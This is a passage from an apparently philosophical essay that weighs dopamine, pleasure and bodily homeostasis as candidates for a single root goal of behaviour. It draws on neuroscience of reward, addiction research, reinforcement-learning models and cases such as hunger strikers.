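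Dopamine has one advantage over happiness as a candidate for a root goal. We can define it without mentioning anyone's choices, and researchers can measure, block and increase it.

### Olds and Milner's rats

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the rats switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain places, some rats pressed the lever hundreds of times an hour, even though they got no food or drink for it. Olds and Milner seemed to have found a part of the brain through which ordinary rewards might work, and people began to call it the pleasure centre.

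Later research linked this effect to dopamine, and the psychologist Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of rewards. He had given rats a dopamine-blocking drug and found that they worked less and less for food, much as undrugged rats do when the food stops coming. Wise took this to mean that the food no longer pleased them. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that Wise's theory was dominant in the 1980s and that they believed it too.

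If Wise was right, the claim that people pursue dopamine is hedonism in chemical terms. But lever pressing shows only whether a rat will work for electrical stimulation or food, not whether it enjoys them. To find out whether dopamine is pleasure, researchers needed a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard the animal worked.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied facial reactions to taste. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats react similarly, so a researcher can put sugar water directly into a rat's mouth and record its expressions without the rat having to do anything to get the sugar.

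Berridge expected blocking dopamine to reduce the lip-licking, but it made no difference. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, two deep brain regions that receive most of the brain's dopamine. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when sugar water reached their mouths, they licked their lips as much as healthy rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, and gaped at it once they had.

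Movement also depends on dopamine, so these rats may have enjoyed food as much as ever but been unable to go and get it. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate food more eagerly but showed no more sign of liking it, which is harder to explain by effects on movement.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks when they refer to processes that researchers observe from outside. "Liking" is the reaction to a reward that shows in the face. "Wanting" is the pull of a reward, or of something that reminds the animal of it, and this is the part that depends on dopamine. It differs from everyday wanting, which involves an idea of what one is after. A smoker who sincerely wants to quit may still feel the pull of a cigarette on the table.

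People's reports also suggest that dopamine affects wanting more than liking. These reports matter because we can't be sure what a rat feels when it licks its lips, and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that the reliable evidence of an emotion is what people say they feel. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and Robinson and Berridge describe patients who had become apathetic about food but gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes when they tasted them. When healthy people take drugs that suppress dopamine, they say they want a reward less, but they don't say they like it less.

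"Liking" seems to depend more on opioids, morphine-like chemicals that the brain makes itself. In 2005 Berridge and Susana Peciña reported a "hotspot" of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens of rats. An opioid-like drug injected there made the rats lick their lips more at sugar. In most of the surrounding tissue, the same drug made them eat more without increasing their liking for sugar.

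Schroeder used this evidence against Morillo's theory of reward events. It also means that a mechanism that steered people towards more dopamine would not be steering them towards more pleasure, so the theory that dopamine is the root goal has to be judged separately from hedonism.

### What addiction shows

Robinson and Berridge explain addiction to drugs such as cocaine, which raise dopamine directly, as the result of a more sensitive dopamine system rather than the pursuit of dopamine. They argue that repeated use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to reminders of it. The change can last for years after a person stops. They argue that it increases "wanting" without increasing liking, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended, even when they don't expect to enjoy the drug much.

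A study that followed drinkers for ten years fits this account. Those who became addicted wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and roughly constant. A hedonist can still say they drank because they enjoyed it, but needs another explanation for why the wanting grew.

An experiment with cocaine users is harder for hedonists to explain. The researcher Marian Fischman let users press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. The dose was too low for them to feel anything, and they said both buttons were worthless. But they pressed the cocaine button more, and often insisted that they had tried the two equally. They can't have preferred that button because of any pleasure they felt or expected.

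This is close to the case that Garson said would refute traditional hedonism, in which a person strongly wants something they believe will bring no pleasure. But the users didn't know they preferred the cocaine button, so we can hardly say they strongly wanted it. The experiment refutes the claim that people do everything for pleasure, but not the narrower claim that all their ultimate *desires* are for pleasure.

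Researchers have also made rats seek out something painful. They placed a rod that gave mildly painful shocks in the cage and stimulated the amygdala, a region connected to the dopamine system, whenever a rat came near the rod. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks. These rats kept going back to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the stimulation did not make the shocks pleasant. Robinson and Berridge think that "wanting" something unpleasant may be possible in a few extreme human addictions, though nobody has shown this as directly in people.

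This does not mean that an addicted person is seeking dopamine. If she were, we would expect more dopamine to satisfy her, as water satisfies a thirsty person. Some drugs for Parkinson's disease let us test this because they stimulate dopamine receptors directly, whatever the patient does. Up to 45% of patients who take them develop strong new urges, and some begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. They pursue these things even though the drug is already stimulating their dopamine receptors. Other patients do crave their medicine, L-Dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. But their craving can continue or even grow just after a dose, and they don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do.

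Robinson and Berridge also mention flight attendants who smoke. On a long flight, they typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end, when they can soon smoke. If craving came from a shortage of some chemical, it should grow steadily from take-off.

The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues disagree with this account of addiction. They think that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape distress, including withdrawal, which would make addiction a way of avoiding pain. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for this reason, but they reply that cocaine withdrawal can be fairly mild and short, and that many people relapse when they are not in distress. Koob's theory would support hedonism, but it would not mean that people pursue dopamine itself.

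### The reward prediction error

Dopamine also has a role in learning, and the best-known theory of that role gives a further reason to doubt that anyone pursues it. In learning theory, a *reward* is a number that scores an outcome, and the learner tries to accumulate it. The learner also stores an expectation of how much reward is coming. The *reward prediction error* is the difference between the two:

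error = reward received − reward expected

The learner then corrects the expectation by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

Suppose a monkey expects a reward of 0.4 when a light comes on, and gets a squirt of juice worth 1. The error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the expectation rises by 0.06 to 0.46. If the same juice follows the light every time, the expectation goes on rising and the error shrinks:

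| Squirt of juice | Expected | Received | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.40 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 2nd | 0.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 3rd | 0.51 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 20th | 0.92 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.93 |

According to the theory, dopamine neurons signal this error. They fire in a burst when a reward is better than expected, fire less than usual when it is worse, and don't change their firing when it is as expected. The twentieth squirt of juice is as good as the first, but the burst it causes has almost disappeared.

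A fuller version of the theory explains what happens when the light comes on. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, describe it as the standard account of dopamine in learning. The error at each moment also includes the change in what the learner expects from the future:

error = reward now + γ × value of the next situation − value of the present one

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, because a later reward counts for a little less. Suppose γ = 0.9, and the light comes on without warning and is always followed by juice worth 1. The monkey expects nothing before the light, so when the light comes on, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The burst has moved from the juice to the light, as researchers have found in many recordings.

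A learner who maximised dopamine bursts would often make different choices from one who maximised reward. Imagine a woman who has coffee at the same time every morning, at one of two cafés. The first always serves coffee worth 1. The second serves coffee worth 1 on half the days and undrinkable coffee, worth 0, on the rest. At the first café she learns to expect 1, so she has no prediction errors. At the second she learns to expect about 0.5, so she has an error of +0.5 (a burst) on good days and −0.5 (a drop in firing) on bad days. To maximise reward she should choose the first café, which gives her twice as much, but to maximise bursts she should choose the second. If the drops cancel out the bursts, both cafés total zero, and she has no reason to prefer the first.

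Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a signal more attractive if it predicts food half the time than if it predicts food every time, which may help to explain gambling. But people don't generally choose a café that makes bad coffee half the time. Someone who cared only about dopamine bursts would also want to forget each night how good the coffee was, so that it would surprise them again the next day.

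Recordings from neurons only partly fit the theory. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024, *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*) trained mice to expect a reward two seconds after a sound began. Dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens and the inner part of the striatum barely responded to the expected reward, as the theory predicts, but those in the outer parts of the striatum responded strongly. Anyone who claims that people pursue dopamine therefore has to say where in the brain, because the same reward can raise its release in one region and leave it almost unchanged in another.

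### A training signal is not a goal

In a children's game, one player looks for a hidden object while the others call "warmer" when she gets closer and "colder" when she moves away. The calls guide her steps, but her goal is to find the object. If she wanted to hear "warmer" as often as possible, she would keep backing away and approaching again.

The prediction error guides learning in a similar way. It changes what the learner expects, and so which actions the learner tends to repeat. The two formulas do not require the learner to be aware of the error or to want it. When a father's baby smiles at him for the first time, a burst of dopamine may strengthen whatever he was doing to make her smile, and he may then come to want her to smile. He desires the baby's smile, and the burst would help explain why he does by giving a cause, like the fuse in the example of the lights going out.

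People who can foresee the results of their actions may also come to aim at reward itself. A person who knows what cocaine does can save up for it and plan an evening around the rush. Some people may plan their whole lives around pleasure. The learning rule is consistent with both this kind of person and the father, so we can't use it to determine which is typical. To find out, we need evidence about what people choose when the two goals conflict, as in the experience machine or the choice between sleep and money.

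### Is the signal one number?

The theory of prediction errors originally said that all dopamine neurons send the same single number to large parts of the brain. That number would not be a goal, but it might combine all of a person's goals. A good argument for something like this is that an animal that can either eat or drink, but not both, has to compare food with water, and the simplest way is to put both on one scale.

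A single stored value does not easily account for changing needs, however. Millidge and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with pleasant sugar juice and another with horribly salty water. Researchers then gave them a treatment that mimics a severe lack of salt, which the rats had never experienced. The rats went to the salt lever at once. If they had stored only a single value for each lever, the salt lever's value would have been low, and they would have needed to taste the salt again before it rose. Dickinson's rat did need to taste again, and it kept going for the sugar water until it did so and felt sick.

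Millidge and colleagues propose that the brain keeps a separate expectation, with its own prediction error, for each kind of reward. In their model, the brain multiplies each expectation by the strength of the current need and adds up the results. Suppose one door leads to food worth 0.8 and another to water worth 0.6. For an animal with a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 0.2, the food door is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the water door 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If the animal then eats but doesn't drink, until its hunger is 0.2 and its thirst is 1, the food door is worth 0.16 and the water door 0.6, so it switches to the water door without learning anything new about either door.

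If this is right, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues looked for this in earlier recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. Some neurons responded most to the banana pictures and others to the juice pictures, although their responses also reflected how much the monkey valued each reward overall. The evidence is thin, as they acknowledge, because it comes from 19 neurons in one animal.

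A larger experiment found less specialisation. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, trained mice to go to one port for food when they heard one tone and to another port for water when they heard a different tone. When the mice were hungry, 72% of 84 dopamine neurons responded to both tones, and when they were thirsty, 62% of 69 did. The neurons responded much more strongly to the tone for whatever the mice lacked. When the researchers activated hunger-causing neurons in mice that had eaten, the response to the food tone grew but the response to the water tone did not. This looks more like a shared signal whose strength depends on need than like separate signals for food and water.

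Dopamine neurons could also divide the error by features of the situation. In mice running through a virtual maze, some of these neurons respond to the animal's position and others to its direction of view or to a landmark on one side, but most respond in much the same way to the reward at the end. This pattern would make sense if each neuron calculated the error from only some of the features. Suppose that when the monkey expected 0.4 and received 1, 0.3 of the expectation came from a sound and 0.1 from a light. If one group of neurons handles the sound, another handles the light, and they share the reward equally, the errors are 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. These add up to 0.6, the same as before, so neurons that respond quite differently can still produce a single error together.

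Some dopamine responses don't seem to be about value. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk. When the flavour changed without warning, dopamine neurons fired more, even though the rats liked both flavours equally and so there was no error in the amount of reward. The response faded as the rats got used to the new flavour.

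In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played pairs of sounds to fourteen rats, with no reward or punishment afterward. Sound A always came before B, and C always came before D. At first, each sound caused a release of dopamine. The response then fell for all four sounds, but faster and further for B and D, which the rats could predict from the sound before.

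To check whether the rats had merely got bored with B and D, Costa and colleagues reversed the order for another five rats, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D came back immediately, even though the rats had heard these sounds many times, so the error must have been about which sound came when. If animals pursued dopamine, they would have reason to pursue unexpected sounds even when those sounds were useless.

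Defenders of the single signal reply that much of the variety researchers have found lies outside the reward signal. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) distinguishes short, strong bursts that signal errors in reward from slower, weaker changes that accompany movement and other behaviour. The slower changes vary greatly from neuron to neuron, but the review argues that the bursts are nearly alike everywhere and differ in only one number. The slower changes may explain many of the responses to movement. They are a less convincing explanation of the responses to flavours and neutral sounds, which came and went with what the rats could predict, just as errors in reward do.

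Even if the reward signal is a single number, many different things contribute to it, and the number alone does not show which of them raised it. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) estimates that people have about 100 unlearned rewards and punishments, such as sweet tastes, pain and pleasant touch. Rolls thinks that the frontal cortex works out their value. Each has its own feeling, so going without ice cream feels different from going without a hug.

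### Rewards that nobody feels

Part of the reward of eating comes from the gut. *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning* (Weber and Yee, 2025) argues that food stays rewarding because of an unconscious signal the body produces during digestion, and that the signal's strength depends on the body's current state. Taste comes earlier and helps the animal learn what to expect.

These signals can work without taste. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2022) found that mice without a working sense of taste still came to prefer fat. When the researchers silenced the nerve cells that carry fat signals from the gut to the brain, mice no longer developed the preference. Sugar and fat act on different sensors in the gut, but the signals from both reach dopamine circuits, according to *Learning of food preferences* (2021). *Dopamine subsystems that track internal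 states* (2022) reports that food and water affect dopamine differently after an animal swallows them, with dopamine released in different places as they move through the body. It also reports that rehydration alone, without the pleasure of drinking, can teach an animal what to prefer.

Dopamine neurons may share one signal for sounds that predict food or water, but not for the food or water itself. Mamaligas and colleagues found that most of the neurons they recorded responded to both sounds, but they note earlier evidence that largely separate groups of neurons respond after the body absorbs food and after it absorbs water.

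Unfelt signals can also make people eat more without making them enjoy the food more. Sung and Small (2025), in *In defense of pleasure*, describe experiments in which nutrients in the gut made people eat more of a flavour, whether or not they came to like it more. In another study, people ate more when their diet was ultra-processed, even though they didn't rate the food as more pleasant. Sung and Small use such results to argue that pleasure doesn't drive obesity. The results are also useful because most earlier evidence that people can want more of something without liking it more came from addiction or Parkinson's disease. They don't show that people eat in order to get the gut signal, which hardly anyone knows exists.

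### Opioids and serotonin

Opioids can increase "liking", but they can also make animals eat more without liking the food more, and drugs such as heroin increase dopamine release too. So opioids, like dopamine, can't be equated with pleasure. Many people who have taken opioid drugs also don't organise their lives around them. Robinson and Berridge cite estimates that fewer than 4% of people given opioids by a doctor for pain develop a problem with them, and that 25 to 40% of those who try heroin become addicted. These rates would be surprisingly low if opioids were what everyone ultimately wanted.

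Serotonin is a weaker candidate for the root goal than dopamine. Common antidepressants such as fluoxetine start raising serotonin levels between nerve cells within hours, but patients who benefit usually wait weeks to feel better. Many people stop taking these drugs because of side effects such as a loss of interest in sex. Someone whose root goal was more serotonin would put up with the side effects, and would want the pills whether or not she was depressed.

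## Survival: keeping the body in balance

In the theory of prediction errors, a squirt of juice is worth 1 to a monkey because a researcher assigns it that number. The theory doesn't explain why the juice is worth anything. An obvious answer is that the monkey needs water and sugar to stay alive. If everything that people find rewarding gets its value in this way, then a mechanism in the brain steers all their behaviour towards survival, whatever they think they are pursuing.

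*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) turned this answer into a mathematical theory. A body works only while its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt stay within narrow limits, and *homeostasis* is the process that keeps them there. The theory calls the values of such variables at any moment the *internal state*. The *setpoint* is the ideal value of each variable, and the *drive* measures how far the internal state is from the setpoint. An action's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive.

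### How a meal gets its value

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of warmth and 4 units short of food. If we measure drive as straight-line distance, Pythagoras's theorem gives:

drive = √(3² + 4²) = 5

A meal worth 2 units cuts the food deficit to 2, so the drive falls to √(3² + 2²) = 3.61. The reward is 5 − 3.61 = 1.39. The same meal has a different value for an animal in a different condition:

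| Deficits before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth 3, food 4 | 5 | 3.61 | 1.39 |
| Warmth 0, food 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Warmth 3, food 6 | 6.71 | 5 | 1.71 |
| None | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A meal is worth more to an animal the hungrier it is, but less if the animal is also cold, because food then solves a smaller part of its problem. If the animal needs nothing, eating makes it worse off by taking it past its setpoint.

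Real animals show all three effects. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier. A shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. As Keramati and Gutkin put it, "one does not play chess, or even search for sex, on an empty stomach." *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* (van Swieten and Bogacz, 2020) notes that salt attracts rats when they lack it but becomes unpleasant once they have enough.

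This definition of reward avoids the circularity of earlier theories, which held that animals seek reward and that reward is whatever animals seek. We can measure an animal's temperature, for example, without watching what it chooses. Two of the conditions for a root goal are that we can specify it and that we can measure it independently of choices, and bodily balance meets both better than "satisfaction" does.

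In practice, researchers don't always take advantage of this. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, used the theory to simulate rats that were short of salt. They inferred the setpoint from behaviour, choosing it and several other numbers so that the simulated rats would drink sodium and potassium solutions in the same proportions as real ones. The units raise a similar difficulty, because the formula requires a figure for how many degrees of warmth are as bad to lose as a gram of sugar, which can't be measured with a thermometer.

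### Why seeking reward keeps the body in balance

Physiologists had long described animals as keeping their bodies close to a setpoint, while learning theorists described them as collecting as much reward as they could. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, on their definition of reward, the two descriptions imply the same behaviour. The proof requires that animals discount the future, meaning that a reward or a deviation from the setpoint counts for less the later it comes.

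Take an animal with a drive of 5 that can get back to its setpoint in two steps by three different routes. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the totals are:

| Drive along the route | Rewards | Discounted reward | Discounted deviation | Reward without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 → 1 → 0 | 4, then 1 | 4.9 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 → 4 → 0 | 1, then 4 | 4.6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 → 9 → 0 | −4, then 9 | 4.1 | 9 | 5 |

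The route with the most discounted reward is also the one with the least discounted deviation. This isn't a coincidence, because on any route that ends at the setpoint:

discounted reward = starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted deviation

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example. Every route starts with the same drive, so the only way to get more reward is to have less deviation.

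If γ is 1, the last term disappears and every route earns 5. An animal that didn't discount would have no reason to avoid the route through 9, even if a drive of 9 might kill it, because recovering later would make up for any loss. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount rewards.

The theorem also explains why animals sometimes move away from the setpoint on purpose, which Clark Hull's 1940s version of the theory could not. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance, accepting a small deviation now to prevent a larger one later. A person who puts on a coat before leaving a warm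 house does the same.

The formula for drive combines any number of needs into a single value. If all human behaviour worked like this, reducing drive would come close to being a root goal, though one that guides a mechanism rather than one people have in mind. But the theorem can't show that all behaviour works like this, because it follows by algebra from defining reward as the reduction of drive. It holds whether or not people also find other things rewarding.

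### Saccharin

Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s and then lost support, partly because animals will work for things that meet no need. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, give two of the classic findings. Animals keep eating after researchers put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no nutrients.

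Keramati and Gutkin reply that an animal can't wait for digestion to find out what a food has done for it. They propose that the brain uses taste to estimate how much the food will reduce the drive, and calculates the reward from that estimate. Saccharin tastes like sugar, so the brain overestimates how much it will reduce the drive. On this account, an animal that consumes saccharin is still trying to keep its body in balance.

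An experiment from 1969 supports them. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water, and the researcher then replaced it with a new key. For some animals, the new key delivered water to the mouth, and they pecked it until they were no longer thirsty. For others, it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, and they never got into the habit of pecking it. Yet when animals got some of their water by each route, the total amount determined when they stopped. The animals seem to have needed to taste the water to learn what to do, but not to know when they had had enough.

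Rats that are short of sodium and have never tasted sodium chloride or lithium chloride drink one as readily as the other. Lithium doesn't correct the deficit, but it stimulates the same taste nerves as sodium. The rats refuse potassium chloride, which doesn't stimulate those nerves.

The mice that Li and colleagues studied came to prefer fat they couldn't taste, so taste can't be the only source of estimates. But the theory can account for this by adding the gut as a second source.

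It is harder to explain why the mistake about saccharin would last. Duriez and colleagues assume that an animal corrects its estimate after each drink, much as the monkey corrected its expectation of juice. With a learning rate of 0.1, an animal that starts by valuing saccharin at 2 units will value it at only about 0.24 after twenty drinks, so the preference should fade. Yet many people drink diet cola for decades, and they chose it because they know it has no calories. A defender can say that evolution fixed the value of sweetness too firmly for experience to change it. That may be right, but then sweetness itself is part of what steers people, even though it once served survival.

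Keramati and Gutkin make a similar concession about very tasty food. To explain why people keep eating it when they are full, they add to the reward a bonus, *T*, that doesn't depend on need. They show that, with one simple form of the drive, this bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by *T*/2*K*, where *K* is the amount of nutrient in a portion. If *T* = 4 and *K* = 2, the animal behaves as if its ideal level were 1 unit higher. An observer could therefore describe the overeater as keeping perfectly to a setpoint, but the observer would be inferring that setpoint from what the overeater chose, and it would no longer be the level that is good for the body.

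### Setpoints for money and moral worth

Simple needs can produce complicated behaviour, so it is not by itself an objection that most of what people do in a day has no direct connection with temperature or blood sugar. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) simulated a four-legged animal with eight joints and two nutrients to keep in balance. The animal earned reward for bringing its nutrient levels closer to their setpoint, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. From this, it learned to control its legs and forage for red and blue food.

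The researchers then looked at food that contains too much of one nutrient and too little of the other. Animal species handle this imbalance in different ways. The researchers reproduced three of the patterns that biologists have found by changing how the simulated body processed nutrients. Similarly, a man's commute, spreadsheets and argument with his landlord might all serve his need for food and warmth.

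Some activities are hard to explain as ways of keeping the body in balance. Juechems and Summerfield point out that people work tirelessly to solve a puzzle or climb a mountain when the only apparent reward is having done it. They propose that people learn new setpoints for things like financial stability, moral worth and physical health, and act to get closer to them, just as they eat when hungry. For example, a school student who decides to become a lawyer works out that she needs good exam results and stays at home to study, without comparing every possible future.

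Some behaviour seems to fit this theory. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to work until they have earned a fixed amount and then go home, even on busy days when they could earn more by staying out. In their own experiment, people ran an imaginary zoo and chose between offers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People considered both the size of each offer and which animal they were short of, as the theory predicts. But the payment rule rewarded balance, so the experiment doesn't show that people pursue it by nature.

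Unlike the setpoint for body temperature, which is a fact about the body and which a person must stay near to survive, a setpoint for moral worth is just whatever level the person is trying to reach. Including setpoints of this kind turns the theory from a claim that people pursue survival into a claim that they have many goals and try to get closer to them, which is true of almost anyone with goals. Juechems and Summerfield don't claim that even the extended theory covers everything. They accept that people sometimes do things just because they like them, such as lingering at a party after they have done their social duty.

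In 2014, Keramati and Gutkin wrote that their theory could not yet explain social rewards or novelty, because neither had a known regulatory system. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites evidence that the brain regulates an animal's social contact much as it regulates food and water. If so, company would have a real setpoint that researchers could find without inferring it from the animal's choices. Even then, a person who seeks company would be pursuing company, and survival would explain at most why the need evolved.

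### One combined value or one module per need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the best way to handle conflicting bodily needs is to combine them into one number and optimize it. Its simulated agents moved around a grid containing four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent could see only the nine squares around it. It had 30,000 steps to learn to keep four internal variables near their setpoint of 5. Each variable started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 with every step.

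One kind of agent had a single network, which learned from the reduction in the agent's overall drive. The other had four smaller networks, or modules. Each learned only from changes in its own variable and scored every possible move. The agent added up the scores and usually made the move with the highest total. If the food module scored north at 5 and south at 1, and the water module scored north at 0 and south at 3, the agent would go north, by 5 to 4. Both kinds of agent had about the same total number of adjustable connections.

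The modular agents did better in several ways:

- They reached a stable balance sooner, while the single-network agents first overshot their setpoints.
- They needed almost no random exploration. The single-network agents improved as the researchers lengthened an initial period of mostly random moves, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agents did as well as the best of them, or better, with practically no such period.
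- They coped better with a sudden change. After 15,000 steps, the researchers fixed one variable at 20, a level no agent had experienced. The modular agents kept the other three in balance, whereas the single-network agents lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues attribute the second result to conflict between the needs. While the food module controls the agent, it takes the agent to places where the water module would not have taken it, and the water module learns about them.

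The third result may depend partly on the formula for drive, which in these simulations was the square root of the sum of the deviations' fourth powers. If the only deviation is a food deficit of 1, eating cuts the drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. If another variable is also stuck 15 above its setpoint, the same food cuts the drive from about 225.002 to 225, a reward of about 0.002. The single-network agent then has almost nothing to gain from looking after its other needs. Simply adding the squared deviations would also combine the needs into a single number, but the food would still bring a reward of 1. So the test may count against this formula rather than against combining needs into one number.

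*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) reports a larger set of simulations by the same researchers. Modular agents again coped better than single-value agents with changing environments, and they were also better at keeping their variables in balance as the number of needs grew. The researchers suggest that this may explain why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

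A simulation can refute the argument that a creature with many needs *must* combine them into one reward to behave sensibly. It can't show how human brains work, since evolution may not have found the better design. The modular agents combined their needs only when choosing a move, and no module learned from the total. Even this total may be unnecessary. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* describes a model in which each need, bodily or social, has its own group of neurons. A group becomes more active as its need grows and suppresses the others, so the needs compete for control.

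### Minimising surprise

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed an even more general principle, that living things act to minimise surprise. In his technical sense, the surprise of a state is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding that kind of organism in that state. Living people nearly always have a temperature near 37°C, so a temperature of 41°C is very surprising in this sense, even if a doctor expected it. *Answering Schrödinger's question* explains that an organism can stay alive in only a small range of states, so to survive it must keep to states that are probable for it. Organisms can't calculate surprise directly, so on Friston's theory they minimise free energy, a related quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.

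Keramati and Gutkin equate their drive with surprise, so each extra unit of drive makes a state about 2.7 times less probable. The meal that cut the cold animal's drive by 1.39 therefore moved the animal into a state about four times as probable as its previous one.

An organism could in principle reduce surprise by changing its expectations instead of its condition. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* considers a person with a temperature of 39.8°C. If her body came to treat that as normal, she would not live long. She has to do something about it, such as see a doctor.

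The best-known objection to Friston's principle is that the easiest way to avoid surprises would be to sit in a dark room and never come out. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action can't just be for reducing surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* sets out the usual reply, that surprise depends on what the organism expects given its own model of the world. Evolution and experience have given people a model in which they eat, drink and move around. Being shut in a dark room is very surprising under that model, so they avoid it.

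The reply answers the objection, but it makes the principle much less informative. Some monks have lived for years in bare cells, and some people spend their savings on trips to places where they don't speak the language. We can say that each is acting on a different model, but if our only evidence for the models is where people go, the principle fits whatever they do. The claim that the mother in Hume's example nursed her child for satisfaction has the same weakness. For temperature and blood sugar, we do have independent evidence of what the body "expects", but there the principle is much the same as the theory of drives.

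Friston's followers don't generally claim that people do everything to stay alive. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of wanting to go to a fancy restaurant. That goal is connected with the need to eat, but it can lead people to look for a restaurant when they aren't hungry. The need for food would then explain where the goal came from, though it wouldn't be what the diners are pursuing.

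### People who give up survival

Keeping the body in balance and staying alive are not quite the same goal, but lifelong anaesthesia could serve both, just as it would suit someone who wanted only to avoid pain. If machines held a sleeper's temperature, water and blood sugar at their ideal values until she was 120, she would achieve both goals better than almost anyone alive. Few people would accept this, which suggests that they want survival largely for what they can do with it.

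People also accept small risks of death for other things. Suppose a man can earn $1,000 a year more as a roofer than in a warehouse, but roofing raises his chance of dying in a given year by 1 in 10,000. A man who wanted only to survive could still take the roofing job if the extra money made him safer in some other way, perhaps by paying for better medical care. But he may well spend it on a holiday. He would then be accepting a higher risk of death for something other than survival, which he wouldn't do if survival were his one root goal.

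Dangerous sports are an even harder case, because people pay to do them. Keramati and Gutkin's theory predicts caution. Their simulated animal, choosing between two places that offered the same amount of food on average, learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply, because one severe shortage is worse than many slight ones. A climber who goes up a cliff without a rope takes a far worse gamble, because she risks her life and gains nothing her body needs. She may be careful and skilled, and she may badly want to survive, but she wants to make the climb enough to accept a greater risk of death than if she had stayed at home.

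A defender of the survival theory can argue that the roofer and the climber underestimate the danger, but this can't explain hunger strikers who starve to death. In 1981 ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland died on hunger strike in a protest over their status as prisoners, although they had food available throughout. The first of them may have hoped that the government would give in, but others carried on after the first deaths had shown that it might not.

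The theory of drives implies that food should have become more rewarding to these men every day, and that their growing hunger should have made everything else matter less. Keramati and Gutkin also simulated how an animal learns to avoid dangerous extremes. A simulated animal that started 30 units from its setpoint never went more than 40 units from it in a million steps. The prisoners moved steadily away from theirs, although they could have started eating again at any meal. Juechems and Summerfield's extension can describe them as reducing their distance from a political goal, but then that goal outweighed survival.

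Suicide is also evidence against the claim that everyone puts survival first. Hundreds of thousands of people die by suicide every year. Many of them were ill or in great distress, so a defender might say that illness had disturbed a mechanism that otherwise promotes survival. This is reasonable in many cases. Suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, which suggests that the wish to live is usually strong and can return. But the reply limits the theory to people in good health, and illness can't explain the choices of all the hunger strikers. Many people in a suicidal crisis also say they want their suffering to stop. For them, ending pain has become more important than staying alive, which is closer to what Bentham would have predicted.

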